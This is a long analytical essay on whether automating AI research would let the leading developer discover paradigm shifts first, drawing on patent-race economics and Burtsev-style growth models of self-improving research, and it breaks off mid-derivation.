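# Whether automated AI research lets the leading developer discover paradigm shifts first

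## The question and the terms it needs

A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, build the most capable AI models. They compete on money, chips and ideas about how to design and train a model. Most of those ideas refine the existing method, but a few change the method itself. Such changes have a reputation for altering which company leads, because a company that trails under the old method may do well under the new one. AI systems now do a growing part of this research, so the company with the best systems may also be the most likely to find the next change of method. If so, the leader would make most of the breakthroughs that once gave followers a chance to catch up.

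### Refinements and paradigm shifts

A within-paradigm improvement is a gain in efficiency or capability that a developer makes by refining the approach it already uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this "shifting the curve" in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The curve relates training spending to the resulting model's score. If a $10 million model solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, an innovation that doubles efficiency would achieve the same score for $5 million. Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds such "compute multipliers", many of about 1.2 times, some of about 2 times, and occasionally one of about 10 times.

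His main case is DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024. It came close to the leading American models on some tasks at a much lower training cost, which he credits mostly to engineering. DeepSeek improved how it managed the key-value cache (the memory where a model keeps intermediate results for text it has already read) and went further with "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. V3 was still the same kind of model as its predecessors.

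A paradigm shift is a change of architecture, training method or learning signal that makes possible gains that further tuning of the old approach could not achieve. Amodei's example is the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Until then, developers had mainly scaled up pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast amount of internet writing. OpenAI and others then added a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out a chain of reasoning and training rewards it for a right answer. This changed the learning signal from imitation of human text to success at the task, and performance in mathematics and competitive programming rose sharply.

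The border is blurred, and specialists draw it in different places. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat the reinforcement-learning stage and the extra computation that reasoning models use before they answer as part of the current paradigm. They keep "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures, brain-like hardware, or pretraining that runs on reinforcement learning. They call even continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after release, an "evolution", partly because a large community already works on it with frontier models. Amodei's main example of a paradigm shift therefore doesn't count as one under their definition.

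The size of a gain doesn't determine whether it counts as a paradigm shift or a refinement, since a rare tenfold refinement may be worth more than a modest new method. No one can be sure beforehand that more tuning would have failed, either. But the choice of definition affects the answer. Under the broad definition given above, which includes reasoning models, shifts happen every few years, and there is some record of who made and who copied them. Under the narrow definition, the last clear case may be the transformer, the 2017 network design that all of today's leading models use.

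### What research automation covers

Research automation is the use of AI systems to propose ideas, write code, run experiments and judge results in AI research. AI can do much more of some of these tasks than of others. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an early 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for gains within the current paradigm and 200 look for new paradigms. Both groups spend most of their day writing code, running experiments and analysing the results, so both could automate much of this work.

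By Ball's account, staff at the leading laboratories said at the time that AI wrote most or all of their code, but models were less reliable at carrying an experiment through several days and often failed altogether to produce interesting hypotheses and research agendas. Producing these requires research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Ball adds that laboratories divide scarce computing power between research directions by persuasion and internal politics, which he expects to be much harder to automate than coding.

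*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions an early result of automated AI research. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, found algorithmic changes that cut the training time of language models by 1%. This is AI improving AI, and it is a clear case of refinement. Genewein and colleagues use a wider notion, recursive self-improvement, which includes better code and designs, the data that one generation of models produces for training the next, and the gains that groups of AI agents make by dividing up work.

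### Why a shift might level the field

The older view of breakthroughs rests on two claims. The first is that a shift destroys the value of old advantages. A leader's tuned code, data recipes and staff habits belong to the approach that the field is about to leave, so a newcomer loses nothing by lacking them. The second is that anybody may have the idea. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), gives good examples of ideas that didn't need a giant budget for their first test. Residual connections, one of the major advances of the last decade, amount to computing f(x) + x where earlier networks computed f(x). Training the original transformer took eight chips and a few days.

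Amodei gives a version of the levelling view from inside the industry. He points out that a new paradigm starts at the bottom of its own scaling curve, where nobody has spent much and raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brings huge gains. He calls this a "crossover point", at which several companies can briefly build good models of the new type. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and by January 2025 DeepSeek had released R1, which Amodei judges to have essentially replicated it.

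He attaches two conditions that considerably weaken the levelling view. A company could join in only if it already had a strong pretrained model, because the new stage of training builds on the old one. The opportunity would also be brief, because spending on reinforcement learning would climb towards hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. On this account, the reasoning shift levelled the field only temporarily, and only among companies already near the front. A shift that replaced pretraining outright would presumably help outsiders more. But Genewein and colleagues think it quite possible that the present paradigm will develop mainly by adding components, in which case old advantages would keep much of their value through successive shifts.

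### The opposing claim

The case for a lasting lead starts from the fact that AI is itself a research tool. Amodei writes that because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems, there is "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He means a lead held by the United States and its allies, in a world where export controls have kept China from getting millions of advanced chips. He defines paradigm shifts earlier in the same essay, but this argument doesn't use them and would hold even if every improvement were a refinement.

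Aschenbrenner expects the computing fleets of about 2027 to be able to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and soon to run them at ten times human speed or more. A leading laboratory had a few hundred researchers when he wrote. He argues that the automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, which he estimates as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective compute. The same chips would then do the work of at least 100,000 times as many running the old algorithms. He writes that to achieve this the machines "would need only to accelerate the existing trendlines of algorithmic progress". They could also test many candidate architectures in small experiments, he adds, and might find a much better way to use reinforcement learning, but his argument does not depend on either.

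In the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says that laboratories "may be developing the key paradigm breakthroughs for AGI right now" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at roughly human level across most mental work). He is referring to breakthroughs by human staff in 2024, and he worries that their secrets will leak to China. He discusses automated research that speeds up progress and paradigm shifts that confer a lead in separate chapters, and about different periods. Amodei discusses only AI that makes smarter AI. The claim that automated research will let the leader discover paradigm shifts first combines these ideas, and neither man states it in full.

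Amodei and Aschenbrenner both had something to gain from being believed. Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for a policy that would hold DeepSeek back. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essay. Kannegieter (2024), writing for the security-policy site Lawfare, also objected that Aschenbrenner's case for imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. These are reasons to rely more on the two men's reasoning than on their dates and magnitudes.

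Genewein and colleagues deliberately separate paradigm shifts from recursive improvement, listing them as two of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, by which they mean a system that outperforms large groups of human experts. The other two routes are scaling and organising many AI agents into a collective. Progress on any route may boost progress on another, so that the gains compound, and they suggest that even systems short of AGI could help search for a new paradigm. They also call predicting true shifts "near impossible". They discuss how fast AI as a whole might improve, but not which developer would pull ahead.

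### Four links in the claim

For the leader to discover the paradigm shifts first and profit from them, four things have to be true, and each can fail while the others hold. If, for illustration, each has a 70% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. A claim can therefore be unlikely even when every step sounds plausible.

1. Automation speeds up the discovery of paradigm shifts, and not only of refinements. Ball takes efficiency gains of 400% a year as the human baseline and considers what automation might do to it: 4,000% if gains grow in step with a tenfold larger workforce, 800% if the rate merely doubles, 480% if people had already found most of what was there. He expects the 200 seekers of new paradigms to speed up too, by an amount that depends on how good their ideas are and on how many directions need fresh data from the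 physical world. There is a deeper doubt in *From AGI to ASI*. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model whose training text stops before Newton, and think it highly improbable that it could reason its way to general relativity. If AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones, automation will polish the current paradigm much faster than it replaces it. The leader would then pull away between shifts and stay exposed to each new one.

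2. The leader has much more research automation than its rivals. The leading developer, in this sense, is the organisation with the most capable AI systems available for its own research, whether or not it has released them. The proviso matters, because a company that sells access to its best model also sells a research tool to its competitors. In *Situational Awareness* Aschenbrenner expects wide gaps to open, since laboratories have stopped publishing their advances, and he thinks a few American ones could hold an edge worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. Amodei, by contrast, expected several American companies to have the millions of chips they would need in 2026 or 2027. His durable advantage could hold between countries while no single company had much of a surplus over its neighbours.

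3. The surplus makes the leader first. What counts here is the discovery rate, the chance per unit of time that a given developer makes a given discovery, and it need not rise in proportion to the number of automated researchers. They also need experiment compute, the computing power that goes into testing ideas as distinct from final training runs or serving users. Aschenbrenner considers this the most important bottleneck, and his own estimate is that a millionfold increase in research effort would make progress about ten times faster. If the relation kept the same shape throughout, a developer with ten times its rival's research effort and equal compute would move only about 1.5 times as fast. (He calls the tenfold figure conservative; a hundredfold speed-up would raise the 1.5 to about 2.2.) He also reports an objection from a friend, James Bradbury: tens of thousands of academics work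 on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the laboratories produce most of the frontier's algorithmic progress, and the likely reason is that academics lack compute. Aschenbrenner answers that most academics worked on the wrong problems and did not know what the laboratories knew. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far research labour can stand in for compute, with data on four developers, and got opposite answers from two reasonable versions of their model. For paradigm shifts the bottleneck may be looser, if first tests stay as cheap as the transformer's was, but cheap tests are open to rivals as well.

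4. Being first lasts long enough to matter. The time between one developer's discovery and the first rival's possession of it is the exclusivity period. Several things shorten it. Part of a gain may spill over, raising the productivity of other developers as staff move or results come out. A rival can use distillation, training its own model on the outputs of another in order to copy its abilities, or it can be a fast follower that lets others pay for a discovery and then builds on it, as Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says of DeepSeek in Windows Central. It can also steal. In *Situational Awareness* Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of the automated researcher itself, after which "any lead the US had would vanish", and RAND, the American policy institute, counts 44 attack vectors in its study of how to protect algorithmic insights. A paradigm shift may be especially hard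 to keep, since its core can fit into a short conversation, although Aschenbrenner notes that quantitative trading firms guard secrets of just that kind. How long is long enough depends on what the leader does with the time. About four months separated the o1 preview from R1. At ten times the pace of research, four months would hold more than three years of progress at the old rate, and under self-sustaining acceleration, where progress keeps speeding up through its own feedback with staff and chips held fixed, the gap could go on widening. It would stay small if rivals' automated researchers learned to copy ten times faster too.

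## Probability models of who makes a breakthrough first

A developer with more research capacity than its rivals still needs some luck to find a paradigm shift first. Economists have a standard model of this mix of effort and luck, developed for patent races, where several firms pursue the same invention and the first to finish gets the patent. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) presents an early version, in which each firm's discovery date is random but tends to come sooner the more the firm spends. The model applies to AI developers if research effort replaces spending.

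### The discovery race

Suppose that developer i has the discovery rate

h_i = k · E_i^λ

E_i is the developer's combined effort to find the shift, including staff, automated researchers and experiment compute. The constant k sets the general pace of discovery. The exponent λ measures the returns to adding effort inside one organisation. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery when λ = 1, but when λ = 0.5 it takes four times the effort to double the rate.

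If a developer makes the discovery at a constant rate h, its chance of having made it by time t is 1 − e^(−ht), and its average wait is 1/h. If the developers search independently, their rates add up to Σh, and the leader, with rate h_L, is first with probability h_L/Σh, its share of the total rate.

In a hypothetical example, a leader has effort 10, four rivals have effort 1 each, and 100 small groups, such as university teams and start-ups, have effort 0.01 each. These numbers are not based on real companies.

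| Who is searching | Leader first, λ = 1 | Leader first, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader and four rivals | 71% | 44% |
| Leader, four rivals and 100 small groups | 67% | 18% |

At λ = 1, only the total effort on each side matters. The leader has 10 of the 14 units, and the small groups add only one unit in total, so they barely change its odds. At λ = 0.5, the leader's tenfold effort gives it a rate of only about 3.2, compared with a combined 4 for the rivals. Each small group has a rate of 0.1, so a hundred of them have a combined rate of 10, about three times the leader's, with a tenth of its effort.

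Because of diminishing returns, the same total effort produces more discoveries when many organisations divide it than when one holds it all. Each developer's first unit of effort adds 1 to its discovery rate, while its eleventh adds about 0.15.

Much depends on the exponent λ, and the models tend to assume its value. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) sets the corresponding exponent at one half, so quadrupling a laboratory's research compute doubles its pace. Gan lists this value as an assumption and doesn't estimate it. It also applies to general progress in capability, and the exponent for paradigm shifts could be different.

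The 18% in the table needs particular caution because it assumes that the formula holds for very small groups. It gives a group with a thousandth of the leader's effort about 3% of the leader's rate, which seems generous. Loury's paper allowed for increasing returns at low spending, with diminishing returns only beyond some point, according to course notes headed *Loury (1979)*. If a serious search for a paradigm shift needs some minimum of compute, most of the hundred groups have a rate near zero, and the leader's chance rises back towards 44%. James Bradbury's observation that tens of thousands of academics produce little of the frontier's algorithmic progress is consistent with such a minimum.

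### When everyone speeds up

If automation makes every developer search ten times faster, k becomes 10k for all of them and cancels out of the formula, so the leader's chance of being first stays at 71% or 44%. Giving every developer ten times the effort also leaves that chance unchanged, because it multiplies every rate by 10^λ. Progress in research automation therefore raises the leader's chance only if the leader gets more of it than the others.

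Automation does change how long the leader has a discovery to itself. Suppose there are four rivals, each with a discovery rate of one in eight years. Their combined rate is one in two years, so if the leader makes the discovery first, the first rival follows two years later on average. When everyone works ten times faster, this gap shrinks to 2.4 months. But the leader also does ten times as much research per month, so it keeps the same research advantage, measured by the follow-up work it completes before a rival makes the discovery. Its advantage is only a tenth as large in anything that automation doesn't speed up, such as building data centres or signing long contracts with customers.

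Faster research also makes near-ties normal. *Market Structure and Schumpeterian Growth* models growth in discrete time steps, so two firms can succeed in the same step. If each step is a year and λ = 1, the chance that the leader and at least one rival both succeed within the first year rises from 28% at the old pace to 99% at the new one. A customer who chooses a supplier once a year would hardly notice which firm was first.

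The average length of the exclusivity period depends on how fast the rivals search. Extra effort by the leader makes it first more often but doesn't lengthen the average period. Additional rivals shorten it. At λ = 0.5, the hundred small groups cut it from two years to about seven months.

So far this counts only rivals who make the discovery on their own. Suppose they can also copy it in a way that automation doesn't speed up, such as hiring the leader's staff, and that this takes four months on average. The exclusivity period is then about 3.4 months at the old pace and 1.5 months at the new one, but in those 1.5 months the leader does as much research as it used to do in 15. Automation therefore adds a good deal to the leader's research advantage if copying stays slow, but doesn't change it if copying speeds up as much as research does.

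The leader's odds rise sharply if only it speeds up. If it searches ten times faster while its four rivals keep their old pace, it makes the breakthrough first 96% of the time at λ = 1 and 89% at λ = 0.5. It also keeps its two-year exclusivity period, which is long enough to do what would have taken 20 years at the old pace. Developers might differ in this way if, as in Gan's model, research becomes more productive as the AI assisting it becomes more capable. The developer with the better AI would then have a higher k. Gan assumes a tenfold rise between a system that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Rivals at adjacent capability levels would differ by much less than ten times.

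### Copies that search the same places

When λ = 0.5, ten separate organisations with effort 1 each have a combined rate of 10. A leader with effort 10 could therefore raise its own rate from 3.2 to 10 by splitting itself into ten independent teams, which would return its chance against the four rivals to 71%. So diminishing returns hold a leader back only if splitting up doesn't remove their cause.

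One such cause is correlated search, in which searchers tend to try the same ideas and miss the same ones. Teams inside one company share managers and beliefs about what works. Automated researchers may have far more in common, since a developer can run thousands of copies of a single model. The standard race model leaves this out because it treats the discovery dates as independent. The course notes on Loury describe this assumption as "no externalities in innovation!"

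Suppose the shift could lie in many directions, but the leader's model only ever considers 60% of them because of how it was trained. Running more copies would explore that 60% faster but never reach the rest. If the rivals' models don't have this limitation, the leader's chance at λ = 1 falls from 71% to 43%, and no number of additional copies can raise it above 60%. Experiments are needed to measure how much AI-generated ideas actually overlap.

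The rivals' models may have the same blind spot as the leader's, because the rivals train on similar text or rent the leader's model. In that case the leader still has a 71% chance of being first to each shift that the models can find, and the remaining shifts have to be found by people or a different kind of AI. This similarity also tends to shorten the leader's exclusivity period, because the rivals' models can probably find any shift that the leader's model finds. If each rival's model instead had an independent 60% chance of being able to find a given shift, some of them might never find it unaided.

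An organisation can also plan for variety, as Arrow (1962) recommends in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. He reasons that nobody can confidently rank the possible lines of work at the start of a search, so it is better to begin with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as results come in. He adds that each decision should draw on all available information, which requires results to flow freely between projects. A large developer has that flow internally, while competing companies keep their failures secret and repeat one another's unsuccessful work. The leader is therefore better able to coordinate a broad search, provided that its researchers propose different ideas.

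For now, people may supply the variety of ideas. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional, imagines a brilliant human researcher with an army of automated juniors who run countless versions of an experiment based on his idea. Ball doubts that the models need great insights of their own for this to transform research. Such automation would multiply the tests per idea but leave the number of starting ideas about the same. It would help most when good ideas are plentiful and testing is slow, and little when nobody on the staff has had the idea that is needed.

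### A shift that only stronger AI can find

In the race described so far, every developer can eventually find the paradigm shift. But some shifts may be out of reach for people and for any AI below a certain level of capability. For those shifts, a developer's discovery rate is zero until its own AI reaches that level.

Suppose the leader crosses the threshold six months before its rivals, with the same efforts and rates as before. At λ = 1, it has a 46% chance of finding the shift while it is the only developer able to search. If it doesn't, its rivals join the search and its chance of finding the shift first is 71%, as it was without the head start. Its total chance is therefore 85%. At λ = 0.5, the head start raises its total chance from 44% to 54%.

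A general speed-up now changes the leader's odds if it changes how much searching the leader can do before its rivals start. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster and the leader's head start remains six months, its chance rises above 99% at λ = 1 and to 92% at λ = 0.5, because it can do the equivalent of five years of searching at the old pace before any rival starts. If the speed-up also lets the rivals cross the threshold ten times sooner after the leader, the head start shrinks to 18 days and the leader's chance returns to 85% at λ = 1 and 54% at λ = 0.5.

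This version of the race favours the leader most, but the advantage depends heavily on what the leader keeps to itself. If a company releases its best model on the day it crosses the threshold, its rivals, and perhaps the hundred small groups, cross at the same time. The threshold for understanding a shift may also be much lower than the threshold for finding it. If the idea is as short as residual connections, a rival whose AI could never have found it could implement it within an hour of hearing it described.

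### Discoveries that take several steps

The basic race model is memoryless, meaning that a developer that has searched for three years without success is no closer to the goal than one that started today. In the early 1980s, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues argued in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest isn't properly a race, because nobody can pull ahead.

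Real paradigm shifts seem to have more structure. According to *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), people reached the past ones only after long work that produced many partial results and failures. The paper concludes that any improvement in the ability to do research will speed up the search for the next shift.

The faster developer is more likely to be first when a discovery takes several steps, because luck tends to average out over them. Suppose a leader works twice as fast as its only rival. If the discovery takes one step, the leader is first 67% of the time. If it takes four steps in a row, and each side must complete all four by itself, the leader is first 83% of the time. This increase depends on secrecy. If every intermediate result leaks immediately, both sides start each step together, so only the last step decides who is first, and the leader's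 chance falls back to 67%.

Experience can also decide who stays in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues consider two firms whose discovery rates rise with the time they have spent on research. One firm could make a profit alone, but both would make a loss if they continued until one succeeded. The firm that started later then gives up at once, however small the other's head start, even though it would have had a fair chance of succeeding first. It has no reason to try to outlast the leader, because the leader will reach the break-even level of experience first and stay in from then on.

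This result weakens when the model splits research into two stages, a preliminary invention and its development. A firm that trails in the first stage may still make the preliminary invention first, overtake its rival and perhaps drive it out, so it sometimes has reason to continue. Followers also stay in the race when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, because a follower may catch up before the leader can respond. AI research seems largely to meet both conditions, since laboratories conceal what they are working on and a paradigm shift resembles a preliminary invention that opens a new stage.

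A leader's experience helps more in that new stage if the shift builds on the old approach, as reasoning models did, than if it replaces it. Experience may even slow a leader down. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a leader relies on its stock of knowledge and cuts its spending, while the follower spends more to catch up.

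### Whether a leader would look for a shift

The leader's effort of 10 assumes that it puts all its resources into finding the shift, but it may prefer to use some of them elsewhere. If every developer divides its staff as in Ball's illustration, with 800 people on refinements for every 200 on new paradigms, all their efforts fall by the same proportion and the odds stay the same. But a company that is behind has reason to gamble on finding the shift. If the leader puts a fifth of its resources into the search while its four rivals put in everything they have, its effort is 2 against their total of 4. Its chance of being first then drops to 33% at λ = 1 and 26% at λ = 0.5. For even odds, the leader would have to commit 40% of its resources at λ = 1, and at λ = 0.5 even all of its resources would not be enough.

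Automation could shift the 800/200 split in either direction. Automated researchers are probably better at refinement, where a quick test shows whether a change worked, which makes refinement a more attractive use of each extra chip. But if they soon exhaust the available refinements, one possibility Ball considers, the leader will have spare capacity and little to use it for except searching for a paradigm shift.

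#### Arrow's replacement effect

Arrow gave the classic reason why a dominant firm might not try very hard to make a breakthrough. Suppose the leader earns $10 billion a year from its present models and would earn $15 billion from a new approach that makes them obsolete. The leader would gain only $5 billion a year from the discovery, while a newcomer with no existing product would gain the full $15 billion. In Arrow's notation, the monopolist's incentive is P′ − P, its profit after the invention minus its profit before, while an inventor in a competitive industry can earn P′. Economists call the deduction of P the replacement effect.

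Arrow called a cost reduction drastic when the full monopoly price under the new method would be below the old production cost. He proved that the monopolist also has the weaker incentive to innovate for smaller reductions. A monopolist sells less than a competitive industry would, so the same saving per unit applies to fewer units.

Arrow's monopolist is a special case because nobody else can invent. Arrow says that a temporary monopoly, gained through an earlier innovation and open to challenge from new inventors, is closer to the competitive case. A leading AI developer has at most this kind of temporary monopoly. In Gan's model, too, more laboratories make each one race harder, although the model does not distinguish refinements from paradigm shifts.

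Cheap automated effort weakens the replacement effect in practice, because it lowers the cost of searching without changing the gain. A search that costs the equivalent of $8 billion a year is profitable only for the newcomer, while one that costs $1 billion is profitable for the leader too. The newcomer still has the stronger reason to spend more, but the leader no longer has a reason to stay out. This requires the whole search to become cheap, and experiment compute may well remain expensive even when research labour doesn't.

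The leader also has a reason to innovate that newcomers lack. A shift that makes AI cheaper to train or run is worth more to a company with more customers, since it saves money on every answer its models produce. Gilbert finds modest support in the empirical literature for the idea that such process innovations are more profitable for large firms. For new products, he finds little evidence that monopoly helps innovation and some evidence that competition does. A paradigm shift in AI can lower costs, lead to new products, or both.

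#### Gilbert and Newbery on pre-emption

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery studied the case Arrow had excluded, in which a newcomer can also invent. In their 1982 model, the monopolist and the newcomer bid for a patent by spending on research, and whoever spends more is certain to win. Suppose the company in the earlier example would still earn $15 billion with the new approach, but the old approach remains a usable substitute. If the newcomer gets the patent, competition lowers prices, and the newcomer earns, say, $7 billion and the old leader $4 billion. The newcomer will spend up to $7 billion to win. The leader will spend up to $11 billion, the difference between the $15 billion it would earn as a monopolist and the $4 billion it would earn as a competitor, so it outbids the newcomer and keeps its monopoly. If the new approach makes the old one worthless, a winning newcomer would earn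 the full $15 billion and the leader nothing, so both would bid up to $15 billion.

Gilbert's later survey lists the strict conditions this result needs. The higher spender must be almost certain to win, the patent must give perfect protection, there must be no other way into the market, and the monopolist must face no competition in the old technology. The two firms must also be unable to strike a bargain. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that if firms can sell patent rights, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race and pre-emption disappears. That objection has less force against an AI leader whose advantage is that it is better at research.

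Large-scale automated research would help a leader pre-empt its rivals because discovery would depend less on luck and more on resources. A company that can test every plausible direction comes close to being the bidder who is certain to win. But it would have to be first to every shift that could let a rival displace it. With five possible shifts and a 71% chance of being first to each, it would be first to all five only 19% of the time. Without a patent, the winner is also protected only until someone else has the same idea or copies it, so there is less to gain from pre-emption.

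#### Reinganum's reply

Jennifer Reinganum answered in 1983 with a model in which, as in the race above, spending raises the discovery rate but never guarantees success. The result reverses for drastic innovations. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) reports that the incumbent invests less than its challenger and therefore patents the innovation less than half the time. The replacement effect again explains this, because the incumbent keeps collecting its old profits until someone makes the discovery, and its own success would end them sooner. In 1985 she extended the model to a series of innovations with many challengers, and each new incumbent again invested less than any challenger.

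When the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, the incumbent can again be the one that invests more. Gilbert notes that one can easily construct plausible examples in which it invests at more than twice the rate of a potential entrant. A leader thus has most reason to look for shifts that add to what it already sells, as reasoning models did, and least reason to look for those that would make its present models worthless.

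Faster search by rivals weakens the leader's motive for delay. If a leader earns $10 billion a year in old profits and its rivals will make the discovery in two years on average, it can expect to collect about $20 billion more by doing nothing. If automation cuts the rivals' average to 2.4 months, it can expect only $2 billion. If the winner keeps the prize for good, as in Reinganum's model, losing that $2 billion matters little, and the leader should search almost as hard as a newcomer. But if the next developer rediscovers the shift 2.4 months later, the prize has shrunk in the same proportion as the old profits, and the replacement effect matters as much as before.

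Reinganum's model also assumes that the incumbent and challenger are equally good at research, so the one that invests less usually loses. A leader with much better research automation could spend a smaller share of its resources and still come first. It might also decide to let rivals discover paradigm shifts first, then catch up quickly enough to keep most of its lead. At λ = 1 and the original pace, a leader that turned its full effort to a shift after a rival had found it would need less than ten months on average to make the same discovery independently, or about one month if everyone were ten times faster. Knowing that the shift exists would presumably shorten this further.

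## Growth models of self-improving research and what they say about leads

The discovery race takes each developer's pace of research as given, while growth models are meant to explain it. Much depends on whether each gain in AI leads, through better research, to a larger or smaller one. This determines whether a paradigm shift keeps adding to the leader's advantage or gives it a single boost that fades.

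Only two of the four models include rivals. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, links several research organisations that learn from one another, and Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, follows two competing economic blocs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and Whitfill and Wu model research at a single developer or across the whole field, so their results are relevant to leads only when applied to each competitor separately. None of the four explains who finds a paradigm shift. Burtsev comes closest, because he assumes a shift arrives from outside and works out how it changes the pace of research.

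### A threshold for self-amplifying research

Burtsev's model, from August 2026, follows the research capability of an AI system, x. He measures it by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale, so equal steps in x are equal percentage cuts in cost. Today's capability is 0 and the limit of the current paradigm, X, is 1. Progress then follows the equation

dx/dt = r · (1 − x/X)^β · e^Φ

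Here r is baseline research productivity, which rises with staff and chips. The middle term shrinks towards zero as x approaches X, because the good ideas within a paradigm run out, and β sets how sharply it shrinks. The last term is the boost from AI. It arrives after a delay τ, the time it takes to build an improvement into a new system that researchers can use.

A small gain in capability (x) has two opposite effects on further progress. It makes research more productive, at a rate that Burtsev calls the recursive gain, a. With a = 3, a rise of 0.01 in x would raise research productivity by about 3% if none of the gain were lost. Some is usually lost because AI-written code fails its tests, waits for a human reviewer or never makes it into the next model. The fraction that survives the development pipeline is χ. The gain in capability also brings the paradigm's limit (X) closer and makes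 further progress harder, at a rate σ = β/(X − x) that he calls frontier hardening. With σ = 5, a rise of 0.01 in x slows direct progress by about 5%.

The ratio of the two effects is

R = χa/σ

If R is above 1, the help outweighs the added difficulty and gains grow from one development cycle to the next; if R is below 1, they fade. Baseline productivity r does not appear in the formula, so a developer that doubles its staff and chips moves faster without making its gains self-amplifying. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether R has passed 1.

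Burtsev shows that the delay τ prevents a small gain from growing at a rate above ln R/τ, however much effort a developer adds. With R = 2.1 and a delay of six months, the gain takes at least 5.6 months to double. A developer that can train and deploy a successor in three months could halve that minimum.

#### A shift as a jump in the frontier

Suppose a = 3 and β = 2. Burtsev assumes χ rises from 0.5 today towards 1 as capability improves. R then starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 when x is near 0.2, and drops below 1 again near x = 0.3. By x = 0.6, the paradigm is becoming exhausted. Nearly all of the gain passes through the pipeline (χ ≈ 1), but σ has risen to 2/0.4 = 5, so R is only 3/5 = 0.6.

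This model represents a paradigm shift as a jump in the frontier, X. If X goes from 1 to 2 while x stays at 0.6, σ falls to 2/1.4, or about 1.43, and R rises from 0.6 to 2.1. Gains then amplify themselves again until x reaches about 1.33. The shift also immediately makes direct progress about three times faster, because the middle term of the growth equation rises from 0.16 to 0.49. A smaller shift would also restart amplification in this example, as long as it moved X beyond about 1.27. Burtsev concludes that self-amplifying progress may come in separate episodes, one for each new paradigm.

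R reaches 2.1 only if χ stays near 1, and it might not. A leader's automated tests and review procedures suit the old method, and its AI researchers were trained on papers about that method. If the new method cut χ below about 0.48, R would stay under 1 despite the wider frontier. The leader would still get the threefold speed-up, but the gains wouldn't compound until it had rebuilt its pipeline.

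Burtsev assumed these values rather than measuring them. He put AGI at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8 for illustration, and chose r so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without any AI help, roughly in line with surveys of experts. Superintelligence would arrive in 2122, also without AI help. With a = 3, the model gives about 13 years from 2026 to AGI and 25 to superintelligence. With a = 15, it gives 4.5 years to AGI and just under 5 to superintelligence. No existing data rule out either value of a. The model is useful for showing the direction of the effects and which quantities matter.

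### Closed laboratories, open exchange and global competition

Burtsev then links three research organisations, so that an improvement at one can raise productivity at the others. The field as a whole can be self-amplifying even if each organisation alone has R below 1, because one organisation's advance improves another's tools and some of the benefit returns to the first.

He compares three such networks. In the closed network, the leading laboratory has an R of exactly 1, the other two are below 1, and the three exchange little. In the open network, all three are below 1 but exchange a lot, and research effort is 20% lower than in the reference case. In global competition, blocs put in 20% more effort than in the reference case, and advances pass between them slowly and unevenly.

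| Network | Delay | First to AGI | First to superintelligence | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 0.3 years | 10.4 years | 16.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Open ecosystem | 0.5 years | 9.8 years | 12.6 years | 2.8 years |
| Global competition | 1 year | 9.0 years | 13.4 years | 4.4 years |

The times are counted from 2026. The open network gets from AGI to superintelligence in less than half the time the closed one takes, even with less effort and a longer delay. But Burtsev chose every setting, including the strength of the exchange, to bring out the contrast. He offers the networks as illustrations of mechanisms, not as forecasts for real companies or countries. The times are also for whichever member crosses each threshold first, so they don't show the gap between that member and the others.

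### When a gap between two developers grows

Take two developers that are identical except that one is slightly ahead, and ignore delays for now. Let K_s be the feedback that each gets from its own improvements and K_c the spillover it gets from the other's, both divided by σ as in R. If ξ₁ and ξ₂ are small deviations from the path the two share, and v is their current pace, Burtsev's network equations become

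dξ₁/dt = vσ[(K_s − 1)ξ₁ + K_c ξ₂]

dξ₂/dt = vσ[(K_s − 1)ξ₂ + K_c ξ₁]

Adding the two equations gives the growth of their joint progress, and subtracting them gives the growth of the gap:

d(ξ₁ + ξ₂)/dt = vσ(K_s + K_c − 1)(ξ₁ + ξ₂)

d(ξ₁ − ξ₂)/dt = vσ(K_s − K_c − 1)(ξ₁ − ξ₂)

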